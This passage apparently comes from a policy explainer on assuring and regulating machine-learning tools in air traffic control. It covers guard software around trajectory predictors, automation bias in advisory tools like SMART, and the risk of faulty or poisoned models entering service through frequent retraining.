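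Taken literally, the pilots' demand would rule out many deep networks, including some that miss fewer conflicts than current software. A provider could first test whether a simpler model performs nearly as well. If it does not, the provider could put a conventional program around the network. Tan describes earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby in which a strongly assured guard compensates for a component that engineers can assure only weakly. A guard around the predictor could reject impossible climb rates, but it would need its own source of position data to catch a false track.

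### Do tools that only advise need less scrutiny?

The US government has defended SMART partly by arguing that people make the decisions. EASA also accepts that some tools need less evidence, but its test is narrower. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, a formal process for showing that users can rely on it. If staff rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

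Tan's review of earlier research supports the concern in Congress that staff may rely too much on SMART. Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and training alone does not prevent it. In one study, explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was right, so they are not a complete remedy either. A signature from a controller or traffic manager therefore identifies who accepted the advice but does not show that it was correct.

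The US controllers' union said it took no part in designing or testing SMART. This weakens the argument that human review will catch the system's errors, because controllers are well placed to say which checks they have time to make. The FAA can reply that SMART advises traffic managers hours ahead and does not separate aircraft. That is a good reason to ask for less evidence than for a tool that helps keep aircraft apart, provided the managers can compare SMART's forecast with one from another source.

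The same reasoning does not apply to the trajectory predictor. If it fails to show a conflict, the controller receives no advice to review. A regulator should therefore judge it by the effect of a missed warning, not by the fact that a person makes the final decision.

### How often may developers retrain a model?

Neither EASA nor the standards committee proposes a fixed interval. EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not allow a model to keep learning during operations. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. The committee's draft has the same limit. The pilots' association accepts iterative improvement if AI components go through the same monitoring and risk assessment as other safety-critical systems.

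Older models lose accuracy as traffic changes, which is a reason to retrain them often. But every update can also introduce a fault or bring in poisoned data. The table shows the chance that at least one faulty version gets through in a year, assuming that one retrained model in ten has a serious new fault.

| Updates | Tests catch 80% of faulty versions | Tests catch 95% of faulty versions |
|---|---|---|
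| Yearly | 2% | 0.5% |
| Every three months | 8% | 2% |
| Monthly | 22% | 6% |

Monthly updates with the better tests carry less risk than quarterly updates with the weaker ones, so the quality of the tests matters at least as much as the interval. The table also leaves out the risk of keeping an old model, which may be larger after a major change in traffic.

A provider and its regulator could agree in advance which data developers may add, which tests every new version must pass and how staff can return to the previous one. The tests should include storms, altered tracks and cases that earlier versions got wrong, as well as recent traffic. A change outside the agreed limits, such as a new data feed or use at another centre, would need a new assessment.

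If airspace closes suddenly, the provider should not put a retrained model into service until developers have collected data on the new routes and run the agreed tests. Controllers can use the current software in the meantime.
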